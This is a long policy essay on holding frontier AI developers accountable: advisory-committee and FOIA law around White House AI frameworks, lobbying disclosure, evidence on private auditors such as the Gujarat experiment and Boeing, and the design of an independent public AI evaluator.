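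The missing facts about August could decide the legal question. Semafor reported that leading developers had yet to see details of the framework that morning, which suggests that officials were only briefing them. But Forlini wrote that the companies had come to review the "current draft", and Axios reported that industry had returned a draft with proposed edits. If each company sent its own edits, officials were collecting individual views, which the act allows them to do in private. A single set of edits agreed among the companies would look much more like the work of an advisory committee.

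The September document is harder to describe as advice, because a company that promises to hire an auditor isn't telling the government what to do. Its suggestion that the steps might later become law comes closest to a recommendation. Zuckerberg's remark that the leaders had drafted a list of principles would matter more if the president had asked them for proposals on federal policy.

Trump had not named the ten-person committee by early December. He created the Super Intelligence Force instead, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists only federal officials as members. The act does not cover a body made up only of officials, and under *In re Cheney* such a body can invite company executives to its meetings as long as they have no vote or veto. The Force has also agreed to communicate with the six signatories through the Frontier Model Forum. AI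 developers, not officials, founded the Forum, so under *Public Citizen* the act probably does not cover it either, unless officials start to direct its work.

If Trump appoints outsiders, the exemption for national intelligence could matter. Clayton, who chairs the Force, is also the official who can declare that an intelligence committee is unable to comply. But the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so a court might not accept that a committee serving it belongs to Clayton's intelligence office.

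### A lawsuit over a Pentagon panel

As of early December, there was no known lawsuit under the act over either White House meeting, but a similar dispute had reached court. On 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future warfare and the technology it will need. Its leaders are Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI; Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House.

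Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on 2 November. Their complaint, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), argues that the panel has no published charter, has held at least two closed meetings and has no member likely to question the military use of AI. The groups want the court to stop the project until it follows the act, and to bar officials from acting on its recommendations in the meantime.

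The Pentagon replied that MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, applies conflict-of-interest safeguards to the study, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Scott Amey of POGO said the department was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service" (Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026)).

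That description could help the Pentagon, because in *Byrd v. EPA* (1999) the D.C. Circuit held that the act did not cover a panel of scientists whom an EPA contractor had selected and managed. The comparison is weak if Hegseth's staff, rather than MITRE, chose Musk and Luckey. Hegseth's memo set the panel's task and deadline, which favours the watchdogs.

The panel's recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, less than three months after the groups sued. EPIC waited eight months for its ruling on open meetings, so Project Meridian could finish its work before a judge decides whether it was legal.

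### Asking for the documents

FOIA lets people request any records an agency kept about a private meeting. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, as Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) notes, it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Since 2016, agencies withholding records have also generally had to show that they expect disclosure to harm an interest the exemption protects.

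Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, most courts asked whether disclosure was likely to cause a company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for each store's food stamp revenue. The court ruled 6–3 that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

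A frontier developer can easily meet both conditions. It keeps its internal safety tests private, and its testing agreement can include the government's promise of confidentiality. The developer and the government can therefore help to exempt a document that might embarrass them. However, the exemption covers only information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. A developer's report on its own model easily qualifies, but a finding by the US testing centre's staff is exempt only to the extent that it would reveal information the company supplied.

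The August framework is now testing these rules. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text and related records on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) stressed that it wasn't seeking the classified benchmarks, only the procedure, the participants and the legal basis. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

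| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

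The government used Exemption 4 only to withhold the partners' names, which it said came from the developers' confidential customer lists. It did not claim that the framework itself contains business secrets.

The government's grounds for withholding the framework look less secure. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified documents, and in August an official referred to the framework as unclassified. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter rules. The claim about internal deliberation also looks weaker because companies with their own interests had read the text and commented on an earlier draft. The government can reply that nobody took a copy away, or that the text is a protected presidential communication. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

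The refusal still showed that the messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore still writing the rules while they were deciding which of a developer's customers could use a model early.

Getting records from the Super Intelligence Force itself would be even harder. McFadden explained in the EPIC case that a White House unit counts as an agency under FOIA only if it has "substantial independent authority" and doesn't merely advise the president. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit found that a deregulation task force of cabinet members lacked such authority, and the Force looks similar. Requesters can still ask the Treasury, the Pentagon or the Federal Trade Commission for records the Force's members keep there.

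### What lobbying registers show

American companies that employ lobbyists report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they worked on, who lobbied, and which agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. They don't have to report whom they met, when they met or what they asked for. When Anthropic disclosed that it had lobbied the Commerce Department about export controls, for example, it didn't need to say whether it wanted those controls tighter or looser.

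The definition of a lobbyist leaves out many influential people because it covers only someone who spends at least 20% of her working time for a client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who sees the president twice in that time falls far short of that threshold. Talking to most career civil servants doesn't count as a lobbying contact, and neither does a written answer to an official's request for specific information. An engineer can therefore discuss test thresholds with the testing centre's staff every week without appearing in a report. These exceptions spare experts from paperwork for routine technical help, but they also cover much of the contact that gives frontier AI companies their standing.

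The European Union publishes more about individual meetings. A company must join the EU's Transparency Register before it can meet commissioners or the European Commission's senior staff. Commissioners, their advisers and the heads of departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since late 2014, and the Commission extended this duty to other managers in 2025. Readers can therefore count how often a company met the commissioner responsible for AI. But many technical specialists in the AI Office aren't managers, so the duty doesn't cover them, and readers can't learn from a published subject such as "AI Act" which clause the company wanted to change.

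Britain's register is the narrowest of the three. It covers consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, but not a company's own employees. OpenAI could send its in-house policy team to meet a minister every week without registering. The meetings should still appear in the lists that government departments publish each quarter, usually described in a few words.

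| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own lobbyists | Register if they pass the time threshold | Register before meeting senior officials | Need not register |
| Spending | Quarterly total | Yearly estimate | Not reported |
| Individual meetings | Not listed | Listed for commissioners, their advisers and managers | Listed for ministers and the most senior civil servants |
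| What the company wanted | Subjects and bill numbers, without its position | Usually a subject line | A short description |

### The tobacco treaty's stricter rule

All these systems let companies meet officials as often as they like. The World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, which has more than 180 parties, is stricter. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines the parties adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. They should also refuse partnerships with the industry and reject voluntary codes offered in place of law. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

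Evidence that Article 5.3 works is limited, partly because many governments don't follow it. In 2023 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for failing to apply the transparency rules across its departments. The 2023 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, published by campaign groups, covered 90 countries and found that interference had worsened in more of them than it had improved. The scorers oppose the industry, and their results may reflect poor compliance more than a flaw in the rule. Countries that apply the rule strictly also tend to have governments that already want tough tobacco laws, which makes the effect of limiting contact hard to isolate.

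Even a rule that worked for tobacco might suit AI badly. The 2008 tobacco guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas AI models have large benefits. A health ministry can also tax cigarettes without seeing an unreleased product, but a government tester can't study a new AI model until the developer provides it. AI companies disagree in public about regulation, as they did over SB 1047, so officials who talk to several of them may hear real arguments on both sides. If the tobacco guidelines were applied to AI, governments would have to give up the Joint Commitment and most voluntary testing.

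Officials could still usefully apply the rule's "strictly necessary" standard to decisions where a company's technical knowledge adds little, such as how large a fine should be or who oversees the Joint Commitment. The standard would allow a call about a faulty cyber test but rule out Trump's plan to consult the industry about who oversees the Commitment.

### Candour and back channels

Critics of disclosure argue that it moves conversations out of sight or makes people less frank, and they have evidence for both. The Obama White House began publishing its visitor logs in 2009, and the *New York Times* reported the next year that officials were meeting lobbyists in nearby coffee shops, where the meetings weren't logged. After Congress tightened the lobbying rules in 2007, the number of registered lobbyists fell from almost 15,000 to about 12,000 in 2013, according to OpenSecrets, a group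 that tracks money in politics. The financial crisis may explain some of the fall, but some former lobbyists kept similar jobs and stopped registering.

The best evidence on how disclosure affects candour comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that staff had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and they soon agreed to publish them after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, compares the discussions before and after this change. Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data, but they also became more reluctant to challenge their colleagues. The researchers thought the better preparation mattered more. Disclosure could do more harm to AI developers because they have trade secrets to protect and central bankers don't, though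 a five-year-old fact about a model would rarely help a competitor.

In most rulemakings at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, anyone who presents arguments privately to staff must file a summary, usually within two working days. The duty covers meetings, phone calls and conversations in coffee shops, and rivals can read the summary and reply before the commission decides. Because the duty depends on the decision being discussed, it is harder to avoid than a rule that covers only one building or one job title.

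Agencies that deal with frontier AI could keep a similar contact log and publish it in stages. They could publish the date, the participants and the decision under discussion within a week, and the company's request when officials make the decision. If the request would reveal an unreleased product, they could withhold it until the model launches. They could keep attack methods in a confidential annex that congressional committees may read. An official handling an emergency could log the call the next day.

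Companies would have a stronger reason to comply if officials couldn't rely on advice that was missing from the log. A developer that wanted its objection to a test threshold to count would then make sure someone recorded it. A log for the August framework would have shown which companies saw a draft and what each asked officials to change, without revealing any test questions. Logging would work less well when a chief executive raises the same subject with the president over dinner, because courts are wary of letting Congress intrude on a president's own conversations.

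## Private auditors and independent public evaluators

A reader of a contact log could learn what a company told officials about its model, but not whether it was true. The company knows the model best, but it profits from a good evaluation result. An agency that relies on the company for access, staff or software may hesitate to report a bad result. The remaining candidates for checking the company's claims are private auditors, whom the six signers of the Joint Commitment have promised to hire, and a public evaluator independent of both the companies and the officials who deal with them.

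### Why a paid auditor may be lenient

Critics of private auditing expect an auditor to go easy on a company that chooses and pays it. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The auditor wants the company to hire it again.
2. The company prefers a favourable report to an accurate one.
3. The company can find another auditor if it dislikes the report.
4. The auditor expects to lose little if its report turns out to be wrong.

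Nearly every auditor wants repeat business, which creates a temptation to go easy on clients. The temptation is greater in frontier AI because there are so few clients, and losing one matters far more to an AI auditor with three than to an accounting firm with 500. But qualified auditors are also scarce, so a developer that dismisses one may struggle to replace it.

A company may want a flattering audit report or a frank one, depending on who will read it. A developer that fears a disaster has good reason to want frank advice in private, even if it would like a kinder version for customers. Under the Joint Commitment, auditors report to the company's board and nobody has to publish their findings. That gives the company less reason to press for a flattering report, but outsiders can't tell how frank the auditor was.

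Defenders of private auditing usually dispute the last premise, because an auditor that misses a scandal can lose all its other clients. Arthur Andersen did collapse in 2002, after the energy company Enron, whose accounts it had approved, went bankrupt. But the risk of ruin hadn't made it careful enough. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

Auditors may also be biased without intending it. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argued that people can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing who pays auditors might not reduce this bias much.

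### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested such a change with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm had to stop auditing a plant after three years, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports. Despite these rules, plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements.

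All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. About half stayed under the old rules. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
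- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to their accuracy in those re-checks.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules made false passes 80% less likely. Plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

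Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the main problem was the old rules rather than a shortage of honest auditors. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each contributed, though they have weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

An AI version could work similarly, with a public body that assigns auditors, pays them from a levy on developers and repeats some of their tests. But some of the conditions that helped in Gujarat are missing. Engineers can measure the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar number, and testers can rerun an experiment on whether a model can break into a computer, but there is no agreed measure of whether a company's internal controls are good enough. Re-checking 20% of the audits of six developers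 would mean about one re-check a year, so the public body would need to repeat part of every audit. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. No federal statute lets an agency do anything similar to a developer that fails an audit, so honest reports alone might change less.

### Accountants and aircraft makers

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its rules. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, although independent directors now do the hiring instead of managers. The act also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies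 they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not make companies change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen wanted it to.

Some of the best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign auditors of US-listed companies, only some of whom faced inspection because several countries refused to admit the board's inspectors. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. Countries differ in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. Inspection also hasn't made audits reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, although inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones.

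The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated more than Congress did in accounting. In 2005 it adopted a programme that let aircraft makers choose and pay employees who certified designs on the agency's behalf. This was reasonable, because the agency couldn't employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. But while certifying Boeing's 737 MAX, FAA staff never fully understood MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

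House investigators later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, so delegation wasn't the only cause of the failure. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act for it, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them.

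In both accounting and aviation, companies pay the people who check them. The accounting board employs inspectors who can reopen an audit, while the FAA came to rely on Boeing to explain what needed checking. An agency that leaves AI audits to private firms therefore needs enough specialists of its own to find the auditors' mistakes. The US testing centre would struggle to check the audits of every frontier developer on $10 million a year.

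### What US law lets a private body decide

The Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private auditor. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, by agreement with miners' representatives, set working hours for their competitors. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they would control. Congress then passed a law under which industry boards only proposed coal prices and a government commission made the final decision. The court upheld that law in 1940.

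In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency may use private advice. The Federal Communications Commission uses a private company to help calculate the charges that pay for subsidised phone and internet services. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the agency had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for "non-binding advice". The company also had to remain "broadly subordinate" to the agency, according to the opinion as quoted by the law firm Weil (2025).

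In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit stopped the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that disciplines stockbrokers, from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were unanimous on this but split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force the brokerage to close its trading business, which a later SEC review couldn't reverse. The ruling was preliminary, so the court decided only that the brokerage would probably win.

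No court has applied these cases to AI auditors, but they suggest how three possible federal laws would fare.

| What the law lets the auditor do | Closest ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model and report to an agency | *Consumers' Research* | Lawful, because the agency decides what to do |
| Give or refuse an approval that a developer needs for release | *Carter Coal* | Lawful if an agency sets the standard and can overrule the auditor |
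| Halt a release | *Alpine* | Doubtful unless an agency reviews the decision before it causes lasting harm |

A requirement to get an auditor's approval would be most vulnerable to legal challenge if a developer's rivals controlled the auditor. They might control the industry testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September 2026. If Congress required every developer to get that body's approval and gave no agency the final decision, a smaller company could argue that its competitors were regulating it, as in *Carter Coal*.

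If an auditor could halt releases, much would depend on how quickly an agency reviewed the halt. A developer would lose little by waiting three days, but in six months it might lose customers it couldn't win back. Congress could avoid most of the problem by letting the auditor only recommend a halt and giving an agency 72 hours to decide. These limits don't apply to an auditor that a company hires voluntarily, as under the Joint Commitment, because that auditor exercises no public power.

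### California's licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Freedman want governments to license competing private verifiers. Officials would decide which outcomes matter, such as preventing help with biological weapons, and the verifiers would design and run the tests. A government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that misled it or lost its independence. Competition should encourage better methods, but it could let developers look for the easiest test, so the proposal depends on officials who can recognise a bad verifier.

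California enacted a weaker version of this idea when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, was the source of the bill, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 813*. The March 2025 version would have given "civil immunity" for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explained. Legislators first reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, and later removed that too, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows.

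Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to prefer a lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses. Without immunity, developers have less reason to take part. Under the final act, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case. Hadfield and Freedman cite an Ohio bill that would give developers a presumption of reasonable care if they submitted to a licensed verifier.

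SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule would have done little in Gujarat, where auditors also had to please the plants they audited to get more work. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the act doesn't require them to publish their findings about a model.

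Legislators also narrowed the kind of audit the act covers. An earlier draft described an audit of whether a model met minimum safety or security requirements in state law, while the final act describes an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The Joint Commitment's audits have a similar weakness.

On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill on auditors' conduct. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell covered AI audits in California, and they may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Earlier drafts would have banned them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Industry associations opposed the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes the register as preparation in case the law requires audits later.

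### Designing a public evaluator

A public evaluator could test models itself and re-check private auditors' work. The US testing centre already tests models, but only with developers' consent, and White House officials could tell it to stop releasing reports. An independent evaluator would need a law that lets it test models without developers' consent and publish reports even if White House officials object.

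Congress could start by requiring every developer above a size threshold to give the public evaluator each new model, including a version with reduced safeguards, a fixed number of days before release. Because the law would require this access, the evaluator wouldn't have to keep companies happy to get it.

The quality of that access matters as much as the amount of testing. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score for the hours that experts spend trying to make a model fail:

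score = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Independence has a maximum of 1. Access counts as 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those with raised usage limits and 0.2 for those with ordinary customer access. Mehta calls the access weights illustrative. If a company's own staff, with an independence of 0.2, test a model for 1,000 hours with full access, they score 200. In the same time, university researchers with an independence of 1 but only customer access would also score 200, and a public evaluator with full independence and full access would score 1,000.

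The evaluator would also need its own money and computers. Companies could pay a compulsory levy, as listed companies do for the accounting board, so that none of them could withdraw its share after a bad report. Meta is the only funder of its Oversight Board. A founding member of the board wrote in Just Security that this hasn't compromised its independence, but recommended an industry-wide fund. If the evaluator ran its tests on a developer's computers, the developer could see the questions and prepare its next model for them. Renting computers from Microsoft, Google or Amazon would create a similar risk unless the evaluator could hide its work from them.

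A legal mandate offers an evaluator limited protection if officials can remove its staff. In 1983 Congress created an office to test weapons independently of the armed services that buy them. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46. Congress could set a minimum budget and staff for an AI evaluator, but it would have to monitor whether officials spent the money as intended.

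It has become harder to protect the evaluator's director from dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. An agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, according to the opinion quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Making binding rules and suing companies are examples. If the director could do either, the president could probably fire her at will.

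The court left some room for offices without such power. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* suggests that boards that only investigate and report, and bodies within the legislative branch, may still be able to protect their leaders from dismissal. Congress could therefore have the evaluator test models and publish the results, and leave enforcement to the Justice Department. A safer option is to place the evaluator inside Congress, beside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. That office's head serves for 15 years, and the president can't dismiss him. Under either design, if the Justice Department refused to act against a company that withheld its model, the evaluator could publish only that it had asked for the model and not received it.

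The duty to publish should cover the testing method, the result and any disagreement with the developer. A deadline, such as 60 days after a model's release, would stop officials from delaying an embarrassing report indefinitely. The company could review a draft for errors and publish a reply with the final version, but it shouldn't be able to veto the findings.

Rules on later employment would help keep tests confidential as well as protect the testers' judgement. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the oversight board, who brought a confidential list of the audits the board planned to inspect. More leaks followed, and KPMG staff used them to revise the files for some of those audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 over this and other misconduct. An AI evaluator could bar departing staff for a year from joining a developer whose models they had tested, and pay them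 during that year so that the ban didn't discourage specialists from applying.

Finally, Congress could hold a yearly hearing on the evaluator's work and ask other experts to repeat a sample of its tests. It could also make the evaluator's mandate expire after five years unless renewed. Frequent renewal would help legislators correct a bad design, but it would also give companies regular chances to lobby against a strict evaluator.

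### Giving a public-interest group the regulator's access

An independent evaluator can come to share the outlook of the companies it sees every day. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite addressed this danger in *Tripartism* (1991), an article on regulatory capture. They proposed giving a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, to take part in its negotiations with the company, and to sue under the same statute if the regulator won't.

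Ayres and Braithwaite valued cooperation between companies and regulators, because a regulator that overlooks a small fault may get a serious one fixed sooner. But the regulator may later overlook serious faults too. If another group has its own right to sue, a company has less reason to win over the regulator, because doing so no longer guarantees that it will escape punishment. Companies could try to win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

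A consumer or safety organisation could have a few security-cleared specialists attend the AI evaluator's meetings with developers and read its draft reports. The specialists could ask why a test allowed only one attempt, or why a warning was missing from the second draft. This would provide some of the independent information that Cohen and Suzor say the public needs to contest decisions about AI.

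The right to sue would be harder to introduce in the United States, where federal courts generally hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury. The group would also need money for specialists, and depending on donations from AI companies or their opponents could create a new conflict of interest. An overzealous group might make developers less candid by treating every admitted fault as grounds for a lawsuit. Congress could begin by giving the group access to information and a seat at meetings, which carry less of this risk.

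### Accountability and secrecy

The strongest case against protected officials is democratic, since voters can replace a president who runs an agency badly but not a director who serves for 15 years. Chief Justice John Roberts made a related argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him. The court also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, since agencies free of presidential control often become more subservient to Congress.

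This argument is much weaker against an evaluator that can't give orders. Elected officials would still decide whether to stop a model, and voters could judge those officials better if they knew the test results. But publishing is also a power, because a mistaken report could cut a company's value by billions of dollars. The public could hold the evaluator accountable through the company's right of reply, repeat tests by outsiders and yearly hearings, without letting the president rewrite its findings.

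Some findings may need to stay secret, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. Other overseers have dealt with this by writing two versions. The Pentagon's weapons testers send classified findings to Congress and publish an unclassified annual report. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation can see secret material and writes public reports for Parliament. An AI evaluator could publish its method, its main conclusion and the number of findings it withheld, and give legislators the rest.

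Some findings would still be too dangerous to describe for a while, even in general terms, and the public would have to trust a few legislators and specialists with security clearances. Officials could abuse this secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring written reasons for withholding a finding and a review of the decision every six months.

A public evaluator would mainly improve testing agreements, and could help check whether companies keep their pledges. The other kinds of standing need different constraints, and the evidence for some of these is much stronger than for others.

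| Company's standing | Best-supported constraint | Evidence for it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | An independent evaluator with guaranteed access and a duty to publish | The Gujarat experiment supports independent re-checks, though not in AI | No federal statute requires developers to submit models |
| Signed pledge | Laws that punish companies for breaking public promises | Facebook's $5 billion settlement | Vague or modest promises are hard to enforce |
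| Seat on an advisory committee | Open meetings and public records | Court rulings that opened up the national AI commission | Separate private calls and committees made up of officials |
| Company staff in public posts | Recusal, with detailed public waivers | A criminal statute, but little research on its effects | Private advice to a company after leaving office |
| Public contract | Portable data and several suppliers | The Pentagon's agreements with other developers after its dispute with Anthropic | Suppliers that want the same policies or share one cloud provider |
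| Government shareholding | A separate fund with no role in testing | Reasoning from conflicts of interest, with no AI fund to study | The government still gains from lenient rules |
| Private advice to officials | A contact log for each decision | Existing practice at the Federal Communications Commission | The president's own conversations |
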